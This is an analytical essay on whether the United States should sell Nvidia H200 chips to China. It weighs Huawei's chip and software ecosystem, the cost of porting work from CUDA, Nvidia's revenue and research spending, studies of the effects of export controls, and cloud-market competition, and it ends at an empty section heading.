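China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, according to the Asia Society, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. The controls therefore can't have created the policy, but they may have made it more effective. China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the effort and wasted billions. After eight years of government support, Chinese AI companies were still buying almost entirely from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason to try Huawei, which government funding had not done.

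Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring Chinese customers back to American chips. IFP expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips by telling public bodies to buy them and barring foreign ones from critical infrastructure. Even ITIF says that China stopped its companies from buying Nvidia's products in September 2025, soon after Washington had reopened H20 sales, because it cared more about its own chipmakers than about having the best chips. A government with these priorities will not let Nvidia take many of Huawei's customers. In the earlier example, suppose that Chinese factories could make 120 units but Beijing reserved 70 of the 100 units of demand for them. American companies could then win at most 30, however good their chips were.

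Beijing could also replace much of the lost revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. If imports took a quarter of that, Huawei would lose $3 billion, and Beijing has been preparing as much as $70 billion in support for the industry. Subsidies can't fully replace customers, who find faults that officials would miss, but a company with a guaranteed home market would also keep many of its customers. H200 sales are even less of a threat to CXMT, whose HBM matters most to Huawei's future output. Downing describes 2026 as a record year for Chinese memory companies, although they sold almost no HBM, so CXMT can pay for new factories from its ordinary business.

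The Asia Society adds that large H200 sales could free some of Huawei's chips for export. Huawei would then replace lost domestic customers with foreign ones, and its suppliers would get as much practice as before. This is only a possibility, because foreign buyers might not want many of Huawei's Ascend chips while they can get Nvidia's.

Beijing's control over imports also weakens the argument. While Chinese factories can't meet demand, the government can let in American chips without hurting its own companies. Once the factories have spare capacity, imports would start to hurt them, and Beijing would have a strong reason to stop buying. So American sales would be largest when they did least to slow Huawei. In 2026 Beijing went further and held back H200s even though Chinese chipmakers had already sold out, perhaps to protect their orders in later years.

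Supporters' best hope is that Beijing mismanages its policy, or that China's AI companies persuade it to put their needs first. Both are possible. ByteDance and Alibaba are powerful, and a long shortage of good chips would strengthen their case. But selling chips is a weak way to hold back Huawei if it works only when Beijing acts against its own policy.

### Earlier attempts to withhold technology

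Britain's ban on textile machinery exports lasted from the 1770s until 1843. Britain also forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a working mill in Rhode Island from memory.

The evidence from the Cold War is less clear. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. The Soviet Union still bought, smuggled and stole a good deal of it. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and it went on to make large numbers of compatible machines, but it fell further behind in microelectronics. Central planning was probably at least as much to blame as the controls, so the case doesn't show how much the controls contributed. It does offer some support for ITIF, because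 it shows that access to foreign technology can weaken domestic development. Copying IBM drew resources away from the Soviet Union's own computer designs, although the government chose to do this.

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China had a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese-designed processors that had been in development since years before the ban. But TaihuLight needed only about 41,000 processors, while Chinese AI companies want millions of chips. A country that can make enough for one supercomputer may be far from able to supply an industry.

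None of these cases is a close match for H200 sales. The machines that Britain tried to keep from other countries were simple enough to copy from memory, unlike an advanced lithography machine. An H200 is also more like cloth than a loom, because the buyer can use it without learning how to make one. The history is therefore more relevant to controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips, which limit what Huawei can produce, than to controls on finished AI chips.

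The Cold War cases show that one careless member could undermine CoCom's controls on equipment. In the 1980s, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Today the weak point may be equipment that no government restricts. Huawei plans to stack one layer of circuits on another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Epoch AI finds that American controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires, and that the leading suppliers include EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and large, hot AI chips are much harder to stack than the phone chips it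 is starting with.

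## Whether sales keep Chinese developers on American software

Supporters such as Huang and Sacks also want the sales to keep China reliant on American technology, especially Nvidia's software. ITIF argues that switching platforms can cause costly delays, so developers who have done it once may not want to switch back. Supporters also worry that developers who write for Huawei's chips help build a platform that other countries could adopt.

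### How software ties a developer to a chip

A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which provides operations like matrix multiplication. This code can be almost the same for any chip. The framework passes each operation to a library, which runs a routine tuned for one company's hardware. The routine determines how many numbers to fetch at once, where to keep them and which circuits to use. Nvidia has refined CUDA and its libraries for nearly two decades, and routines written for CUDA don't run directly on Huawei's chips.

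Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Its layers closely resemble Nvidia's:

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for writing models | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | MindSpore, or PyTorch through an adapter |
| Software for spreading training over many chips | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed |
| Tuned routines for common operations | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Language for writing new routines | CUDA C | Ascend C |
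| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Running programs and managing memory | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime and driver |

Huawei's CANN supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so a developer can switch chips without switching frameworks. ITIF exaggerates the difference between CUDA and CANN by contrasting CUDA's support for the three popular frameworks with CANN's support for MindSpore, which Huawei developed.

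Most of the trouble comes in the lower layers. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei, explains that developers can't directly use Megatron-LM or FlashAttention, a widely used set of fast routines, on Ascend chips. Huawei has to provide its own versions. Where Huawei has no suitable routine, a program may crash or run slowly. The developer then has to rewrite that part, check that the results still match and try to recover the lost speed.

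### What it costs to move

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much speed training programs lose when they are moved from Nvidia's H100 to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Most of the programs came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. One of them took 128 seconds on the H100s and 563 seconds on eight 910Cs. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's peak speed, and that difference alone would have raised the time to only 168 seconds.

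Software probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch's compiler merges small operations, so the chip writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back less often. With the compiler turned off, even the H100s took 338 seconds. Huawei's compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program.

Across 27 programs from the contest, the 910Cs took four times as long as the H100s on average. The ratio was 2.0 for the oldest program tested and 4.4 for the newest. The contestants had spent years tuning their programs for Nvidia's chips, and in general the better-tuned programs lost more speed on the 910Cs.

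An AI coding agent then cut the average ratio from 4.0 to 2.0, working for up to 18 hours on each program. On four other training tasks, it cut the ratio from 2.8 to 1.5. The tuned 910Cs did roughly 50 to 67 percent as much work as H100s, which fits the 60 percent that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so an American AI model made it easier to switch away from American chips. But these tests used at most eight chips, and in large training runs, communication between servers creates additional problems.

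Tuning also helped with a full-size model. The *SLAI T-Rex* team post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs, starting with a public recipe that used 11.7 percent of the chips' peak speed. The team nearly tripled this to 34.2 percent by dividing the work differently and writing new routines, partly with an AI agent.

Switching to Huawei's chips can create engineering work as well as reduce speed. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two services based on DeepSeek's V4-Flash to a system with 16 Ascend chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the software that connects Huawei's chips to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. One fault silently corrupted the model's output, and others appeared only when real requests arrived. The chips sometimes failed under heavy use, so Yu added a program that checked the service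 every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Both services eventually gave correct results. Yu had deliberately chosen demanding models, and Huawei has probably fixed some of the faults since July. But each fix applied to a particular version of the software, so users may have to repeat some of this work after an update.

These costs depend more on the number of programs than on the number of chips. Suppose a company pays 100 engineers $300,000 each to spend a year adapting its software, or $30 million in total. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install would cost about $5.9 billion at Huawei's September price, so the engineers would add only half a percent. But 16 of these chips would cost about $600,000, and hiring just two engineers would double that. Leaving CUDA is therefore much harder for a university laboratory than for DeepSeek or ByteDance. The Chinese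 companies that Washington has cleared to buy H200s are mostly large ones, which can best afford to leave.

### Running models on Huawei's chips

Inference has moved furthest from American software. In October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software behind its own inference services. On 1 December it added the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of the answers started within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. Waits were short partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input.

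*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports DeepSeek's calculation that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. In October, DeepSeek had given a figure of $38 per GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If that figure was for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the calculations are otherwise comparable, the Ascend earned 46 percent as much. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) puts the Ascend lower, at about one-third the level of the world's top chips.

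The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell B300 and less than a quarter of its 8-bit processing power. Revenue a third to a half as high is therefore about what one would expect from the hardware, which suggests that Huawei's software now does little to slow DeepSeek down in this kind of work. However, these are the company's own figures for one model, and DeepSeek is unusually good at adapting software to hardware.

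DeepSeek has published the code, which saves other companies some of this effort. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted by Chu, says small teams no longer have to start from scratch. They will still need to adapt the code if they use another model or an older Huawei chip.

### Training models on Huawei's chips

Training has moved to Chinese chips more slowly than inference. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported in June that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. A growing number of companies were experimenting with pre-training on Chinese chips.

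A model described as trained on Chinese chips may have been built from one trained on American chips. Huawei's researchers say they trained MindVL, which handles images as well as text, "end-to-end" on Ascend chips. But its largest version started with the weights of DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on Nvidia's H800s. By the formula used earlier, Huawei's main training stages took less than 1 percent as much computing power as DeepSeek had used for V3.

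China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is a better example. The state-owned company pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore and no Nvidia software, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The model has 285 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token, roughly a third as many as V4-Pro uses. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) explains that researchers also redesigned the model to suit the 910C. Xing4.1 shows that Chinese companies can pre-train a large model without CUDA. It is weaker evidence that a private company free to choose would do so, because a state-owned one has political reasons to use Chinese chips.

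### Tools that work across chips

Developers can increasingly support both Nvidia's and Huawei's platforms. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's Ascend 950. In September, DeepSeek and Huawei also released programming tools for Ascend. Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools to reduce reliance*, reports that the tools include libraries for calculation and communication, and support TileLang, a language for writing fast routines without specifying every detail of the hardware.

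Such tools weaken Nvidia's hold on developers, who can use Huawei's chips without abandoning CUDA. They also weaken ITIF's warning that developers who leave may not return. If DeepSeek keeps its software working on both kinds of chip, it can go back to Nvidia whenever Nvidia offers a better deal. A switch to Huawei would then do less harm to American companies, so they would gain less from sales that prevent one.

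But someone still has to tune the routines for each chip, and China has many chipmakers. More than ten of them supported SenseTime's latest model on the day of its release, according to Chu, but that model has only 9 billion weights. An engineer quoted by 凤凰网 says that closely adapting many models to many chips greatly increases the work, so AI companies prefer mature platforms. This fragmentation helps Nvidia unless most Chinese companies settle on Huawei.

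The AI agent in the *TrainBridge* tests also needed a version of each program that ran on Nvidia's chips. It compared that version before and after PyTorch's compiler improved it, and used the differences to guide its improvements to the Huawei version. A company that uses this method to leave Nvidia therefore needs at least a few Nvidia chips.

### How much work has moved

Nobody seems to have measured what share of Chinese developers or AI work has left CUDA, but the chips they use are a rough guide. ChinaTalk estimates that chips Chinese companies rented abroad, smuggled or bought from Nvidia and AMD supplied about 68 percent of their computing power. Nearly all of these would be Nvidia chips. The roughly 90,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 would add less than 5 percent to that total, so most Chinese AI work would have stayed on Nvidia's software for now even without those sales.

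New purchases are shifting faster, and Huawei was close behind Nvidia in Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026. But a semiconductor consultant quoted by Geopolitechs in December 2025 said Huawei's sales relied heavily on a government-driven program to replace foreign technology. At that time, no Chinese cloud company used Chinese chips as its main choice. A public office that has to buy Huawei's chips would have left Nvidia even with the H200 on sale.

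The companies that have a choice still want Nvidia's chips. They have ordered millions of its workstation cards, which also use CUDA. These weaker cards help keep programmers on CUDA too, and each adds less processing power than an H200. Renting chips abroad also keeps programmers on CUDA, without putting any chips in China. The American rule of November 2026 restricts renting, so it may push more programmers towards Huawei than the small H200 sales kept from switching.

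### Whether Huawei's platform could spread abroad

A Chinese platform could spread abroad through China's AI models. If developers elsewhere download a model that runs fastest on Huawei's Ascend chips, they have a reason to try those chips. They could then write more software for the chips, which would attract other users. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei's goal as ensuring its chips can run every AI model.

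So far the Chinese models don't require that choice. A foreign company can run DeepSeek's code on Blackwell chips, each of which probably earns at least twice as much. Huawei also has few chips to spare for export. But its cloud business has begun to offer Ascend 950 computing overseas, so foreign developers can try the platform without buying the chips. Large H200 sales could free more Ascends for export, which would help the platform spread.

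The risk will grow if Huawei makes more chips. Its software should also be better by then, because Chinese companies are already improving it to make up for the chips they can't buy. Selling them more H200s would weaken their incentive to do this, which is probably the best software argument for the sales. How much depends on Beijing, which told companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference even when it let them import H200s. Under that policy, DeepSeek would have needed to adapt its models to Huawei's chips anyway.

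### Whether the dependence would last

Just Security accepts that CUDA gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia, but expects Chinese companies to switch anyway, as some American companies have. Anthropic first relied on Nvidia's chips to train its Claude models and later moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Google's AI researchers made early breakthroughs on Nvidia's chips, then switched to Google's own. Both companies moved without government pressure, whereas Beijing is paying for alternatives and warning companies not to trust American suppliers. Huawei is also investing in technology to make CUDA work on other companies' chips.

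These examples show that large AI companies can move away from Nvidia, but the American ones had an easier task because they could get plenty of good chips from companies with far better access to advanced factories than Huawei has. A Chinese company that rewrites its software still has to find enough Ascend chips. For the next few years, the shortage of Chinese chips may do more than CUDA to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia chips.

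Supporters can also find some encouragement in China's own experience. 凤凰网 recounts that Chinese technology companies resolved to support one another after the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019. The results over the next few years were disappointing, because many AI companies still sought the best computing power available. Reliable access to Nvidia's chips might again lead them to neglect Chinese ones. But access would have to be reliable for years, and it has been unreliable since 2022.

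### What Washington could do with the dependence

Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington can threaten to stop the supply. A cutoff would mainly affect future chips, updates and technical support, because Chinese companies could keep using the chips they own and the software they had already installed. The threat could still be serious, because demand for computing power is growing quickly and older chips soon make up a small part of the total. A cutoff would do the most harm to a company that had stopped adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

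For that reason, Chinese companies are unlikely to stop. Critics in Beijing already cite the H20 cutoff of 2025, and even Hu Xijin, who accepted limited H200 purchases, wrote that China would never hand Washington control over its "technological lifeline". A threat from Washington, even if never carried out, would give Chinese companies a reason to keep a second platform ready. Doing so costs the largest companies little, and DeepSeek's published code is lowering the cost for others.

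A threat to cut off sales might work once, if a crisis came before Huawei could supply enough chips. To prepare for this, Washington would have to allow much larger sales than in 2026, and China would keep the computing power after a cutoff. Officials would also have to avoid smaller cutoffs in the meantime, since each would encourage more companies to prepare for the next. Both would be hard to sustain when each administration can change the policy and Congress is trying to tighten it.

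Nvidia can benefit from Chinese developers even if Washington never threatens to cut them off. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to 凤凰网, they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design to fix a bottleneck in moving data. The visit was probably around the release of V3 in late 2024. Engineers who use a chip every day find faults and write software that other customers can use, and Nvidia would lose this help if they all moved to Huawei. The benefit depends on Chinese companies trusting that Nvidia will be able to keep supplying them, which is unlikely if Washington uses their dependence against them.

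## Revenue for American chipmakers and supply for American buyers

Supporters of the sales also argue that Chinese customers help pay for the next generation of American chips. Opponents answer that chips made for China use factory capacity that American buyers need. The supporters' argument holds if Nvidia has spare capacity, because a sale to China then brings in extra revenue without taking chips from American buyers. The opponents' argument holds if Nvidia can already sell everything it makes, since a sale to China then takes chips from other customers and adds little revenue.

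### How sales would pay for research

A chipmaker spends much of the money for a new chip before selling any. Suppose development costs $10 billion. If the company sells five million chips, each has to cover $2,000 of that cost, but if losing customers cuts sales to four million, each has to cover $2,500. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues that losing Chinese customers therefore makes American chips less competitive and leaves less money for research. *Collateral Damage*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the worst case a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse chips and still lower revenue.

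ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that if American companies lost all their chip sales to China, their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, a quarter of what the industry spent in 2024. They sold about $77 billion of chips to China that year, and the industry spent an average of 17.7 percent of revenue on research. The estimate assumes that this percentage would stay the same after the loss.

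That estimate covers every kind of chip, including memory and the simple chips in cars and appliances, and ITIF says the actual controls are much narrower. The AI boom has also pushed revenue above ITIF's forecasts. ITIF expected the whole American chip industry to have revenue of about $396 billion a year after five years of uninterrupted trade with China. Nvidia alone is on course for about $424 billion in the financial year ending in January 2027, though this includes servers and networking equipment.

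### What China is worth to Nvidia and AMD

In the year to January 2022, the last full financial year before the controls, Nvidia earned about 26 percent of its revenue in China. It counted sales on a different basis then, so the figure is only roughly comparable with later ones. Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and *NVIDIA Corporation*, a compilation of its accounts, gives research spending:

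| Year to January | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

China's share is uncertain because Nvidia often sells to server makers rather than to the final customer. If a Taiwanese company puts the chips in servers for a Chinese customer, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. Even so, China clearly matters less than it did. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that a single direct customer provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the last of these years, more than twice as much as China. Revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion that year, while revenue from everywhere else rose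 by $91 billion.

The clearest loss came from the H20. When the US government halted its sale in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). The charge was larger than the $4.0 billion Nvidia spent on research that quarter. Much of the loss came from the suddenness of the decision, because Nvidia would have made fewer H20s if it had known a year earlier that it could not sell them. Nvidia had also designed the chip for China, so few other customers wanted it. The H200s in Hong Kong are a smaller risk because Nvidia can sell them elsewhere, though perhaps at a discount.

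The H200 has brought in little so far. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 were 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. Larger sales would matter more. The table below assumes a price of $25,000 to $30,000 for each H200 and repeats the ratios of Nvidia's remaining output to China's supply given earlier:

| H200s sold to China | Revenue | Share of Nvidia's expected revenue for the year | Nvidia's remaining output to China's supply |
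|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | $2.4 billion | 0.6% | 24 to 1 |
| 600,000 | $15–18 billion | About 4% | 15 to 1 |
| 1 million | $25–30 billion | 6–7% | 12 to 1 |
| 2 million | $50–60 billion | 12–14% | 7 to 1 |

Chip sales to China large enough to make much difference to Nvidia would also sharply cut the American lead in new computing power. The revenue from these sales is an upper limit on what Nvidia would gain, since it might have used the same manufacturing capacity to make and sell other chips.

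AMD depends on China a little more than Nvidia does, but largely for sales of ordinary processors. AMD reported that China provided about 24 percent of its revenue in 2024, or $6.2 billion. When Washington stopped sales of the MI308 in 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million, an eighth of its research spending the year before. It sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 4 percent of its revenue that quarter. AMD is smaller than Nvidia and has less money to spare, so the argument about research may apply better to AMD.

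### Whether Nvidia needs the money for research

Nvidia's research spending grew by 43 percent in the year to January 2026, while its Chinese revenue fell by a fifth. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier, although it had delivered no H200s to China by then.

ITIF's assumption that research is a fixed share of revenue doesn't fit Nvidia well. Nvidia spent 14 percent of its revenue on research in the year to January 2024 and less than 9 percent two years later, because revenue grew much faster than the company could usefully hire engineers or start projects. Even if Nvidia did spend a fixed share on research, at the April 2026 rate of just under 8 percent, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would pay for less than $200 million of research, about 3 percent of what it spends on research in one quarter.

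Nvidia also has far more money than it spends on research. In the quarter to October 2026, it made an operating profit of $77.5 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share purchases and dividends, one and a half times what it spent on research in the entire previous financial year. Nvidia's research is clearly not limited by a shortage of cash, so a little more from China would probably change it very little.

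Supporters could reply that companies base research decisions on future sales, not the money they have now. A new chip is worth more to Nvidia if it can sell it in China too, so a permanently closed market might lead it to start fewer projects. This is a better argument, but it depends on Nvidia expecting sales of its new chips in China. Permission to sell a 2024 chip, in quantities that two governments keep changing, gives it little reason to expect them.

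### Studies of the controls

A company can increase its research and still do less than it would have without the controls. Researchers have tried to measure this shortfall by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a leading index of chip company shares, as of September 2024. It treated a company as affected if its managers had told investors so on an earnings call. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls, giving every company equal weight so that the largest would not dominate the result:

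| Controls | Increase in research, affected companies | Increase in research, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting of Huawei, 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip and equipment controls, 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The 2022 result doesn't mean that controls encourage research. Most of the companies they affected sold chips and equipment for AI data centres, and demand for these rose sharply at about the same time. CSIS gives this as one of four possible explanations, along with government subsidies, continued access to leading customers and suppliers, and the companies' strong market positions. The sample also leaves out any company that had done badly enough to drop out of the index by 2024. The 2019 comparison is more informative, because no similar boom favored the affected companies. Their patent filings also rose more, by 21 percent against 12 percent for other companies.

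In an undergraduate thesis, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) tested the effects of the October 2022 controls using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change at unaffected companies from the change at affected ones to remove trends common to both. Compton found no significant effect on research spending or on the value of patents and similar assets. This agrees with CSIS, but the data may have been too noisy to reveal an effect, and the method cannot correct for a boom that mainly helped one group.

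The evidence that controls hurt American companies comes mostly from the blacklisting of particular Chinese customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared 126 American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industries. Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6 percent relative to the others, and employment by 6.6 percent. Their shares lost 2.5 percent in the weeks after an announcement, or about $130 billion in total. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. Over the following three years, the suppliers didn't find enough new customers to replace the ones they had lost.

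CSIS presents these as effects of the October 2022 chip controls on semiconductor companies, but Crosignani and colleagues studied additions to the lists over more than a decade, and the suppliers they studied came from many industries. They found no significant fall in capital investment and didn't report an effect on research.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 research poster, however, reports that American suppliers innovated less after the United States blacklisted their Chinese customers, while Chinese suppliers innovated more. The poster is too brief to show how large the decline was, but its finding is a reason not to treat the CSIS result as settled for the whole industry.

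The newest large study, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, examines sales using monthly trade records for 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products that the controls covered with products and destinations that they didn't. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, which the paper calculates is about the effect of a 4 to 7 percent export tax. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, so some foreign suppliers gained while American chipmakers lost. The categories are too broad to separate AI chips from others, and the records don't count a chip that Nvidia ships from Taiwan to China as an American export.

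Differences in demand outside China can explain these results. The suppliers in the Federal Reserve study could not replace the Chinese customers they lost, so their revenue fell. Nvidia also lost Chinese customers, but other customers were waiting to buy more than it could make. Controls probably do reduce research at companies with weak demand elsewhere, but Nvidia has not been in that position since 2022.

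### Whether chips for China cost American buyers newer ones

The argument about supply also rests on the customers who replaced Nvidia's Chinese sales. IFP points out that TSMC makes the processors for both Hopper and Blackwell chips with its 4-nanometre process, and that both generations use much of the same packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. If these are scarce, Nvidia can make more H200s only by making fewer Blackwell chips.

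An H200 has one large processor die and 141 GB of memory, while a B300 has two dies of similar size and 288 GB, so two H200s use about as much silicon and memory as one B300. By the TPP figures given earlier, a B300 has 3.5 times the processing power of one H200. If H200s for China displaced B300s for American buyers, those buyers would lose about 3.5 units of processing power for every 2 that China gained. At 8-bit precision, they would lose about 2.25 units for every 2.

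Nvidia might also have a reason to make this exchange. At the prices assumed above, two H200s would sell for $50,000 to $60,000, and a B300 for about $40,000. This comparison leaves out the import duty and the networking equipment that Nvidia sells with its newest chips, either of which could reverse the result. But it suggests that Nvidia might not put American orders first, which is presumably why the January rule makes sellers certify that they will.

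CSIS's *Export Controls*, a 2026 commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, replies that there is no meaningful trade-off between making H200s and making newer chips. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, uses chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, different packaging from the H200's, and newer memory, called HBM4. Howell therefore thinks Nvidia has no practical way to shift production between the two. He adds that Nvidia was prioritising newer chips anyway, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would let it plan steady H200 sales.

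This is a good answer for Rubin but not for Blackwell, which the commentary doesn't discuss. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) shows that Rubin brought in less than a fifth of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Most American buyers were probably still receiving Blackwell chips, which are made with the same family of TSMC processes as the H200. Howell's point about packaging still applies to Blackwell, which uses much the same newer form as Rubin. The memory supplies are less separate than he suggests, because the same three companies make both generations of memory and could probably shift some of their capacity between them.

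Even if every H200 displaced Blackwell production, American buyers would have lost little supply in 2026. The roughly 90,000 H200s that Nvidia sold used enough silicon and memory for 45,000 B300s, or 0.7 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the year. The equivalent share is just under 5 percent for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and about 15 percent for two million. Any supply lost to American buyers because Nvidia made the chips now in Hong Kong is already lost, whether or not Beijing ever lets those chips in. Nvidia could make up part of the loss by selling them in the United States.

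Several facts would show whether the trade-off was real:

- whether TSMC's 4-nanometre lines were full when it made the H200s, and whether it could have used them for Blackwell
- whether the memory makers had any HBM3E, the type in both the H200 and the B300, left to sell
- how long American customers were waiting for Blackwell chips
- how many of the H200s came from older stock

The companies have published few of the answers, but indirect evidence suggests that supply was tight for much of the year. In May, the Center for a New American Security described chip production as a limit on new data centres, and H200s delivered in August had probably been in production around then. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. Nvidia may have made commitments that large because it expected parts to be scarce, or simply because it expected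 to grow. The reports of unsold Nvidia servers came only late in the year. Any H200s that TSMC made in the spring therefore probably reduced its output of Blackwell chips, but any it made now would be less likely to do so.

### Lost markets and Chinese cloud companies

Supporters worry more about losing the Chinese market for good than about losing one year's revenue. ITIF's model gives only limited support to the idea that Chinese companies would take over that market. In the model, $9 billion of the $77 billion that American companies would lose in the first year goes to Chinese chipmakers and $21 billion to South Korean ones. ITIF divides the lost sales according to each country's existing share of the world market, which makes sense for memory chips but not for AI chips. Once they had enough capacity, Chinese chipmakers would win a much larger share of lost AI chip sales than the model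 suggests, because South Korea has no equivalent of Nvidia.

Opponents see a risk in a different market, cloud computing, where American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete worldwide with Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. IFP argues that H200 exports would help the Chinese companies take customers from the American ones, first in China and then abroad. In its worst case, China imports more chips than it needs at home and rents the surplus to foreigners. This would also work against the administration's aim of having other countries build their AI on American technology.

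American companies as a whole could lose money from the sale of a chip to China if the buyer used it to serve foreigners who would otherwise have rented from an American company. At the $22.58 an hour that IFP gives for a server with eight H200s, one chip earns about $24,700 in a year of constant use. Nvidia would receive perhaps $25,000 to $30,000 for the chip, once. The American rental company could therefore lose almost as much in a single year as Nvidia had gained, and the chip would last for several years.

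But few of the H200s sold so far could have had this effect. Chinese cloud companies were far short of chips for their own customers, and the January rule eases licensing only for chips that go to China and Macau. Foreign customers would have to send their data there, which many businesses and governments would refuse to do. A Chinese company could get around this by using H200s at home and moving other chips abroad, or by selling access to its AI models instead of renting out chips. Selling model access seems more important, because a foreign customer who pays for answers from a Chinese model may not care where the chips are. American cloud companies also lose nothing if their own chips are fully rented.

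If American demand slumped, Nvidia would have spare capacity, so Chinese orders would no longer delay American ones. Nvidia would still owe suppliers for parts it had agreed to buy, and Chinese orders would bring in revenue it could not easily get elsewhere. But American cloud companies would also have idle chips, and would lose more from each customer who moved to a Chinese competitor.

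## Trade bargaining and the risk of economic decoupling

Economic decoupling means that two countries deliberately cut their trade, investment and technology links, though the cuts can be limited to a few products. The United States and China have already decoupled considerably in AI chips, as Nvidia's shrunken share of the Chinese market shows, but they still trade heavily in most other goods. Chip sales might help prevent a wider break in three ways. Washington could exchange chips for Chinese concessions, continued sales could give both countries more to lose from a conflict, and Beijing might hold back its own restrictions while the chips kept coming. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a sale could calm relations without winning any concessions.

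### How trade links become weapons

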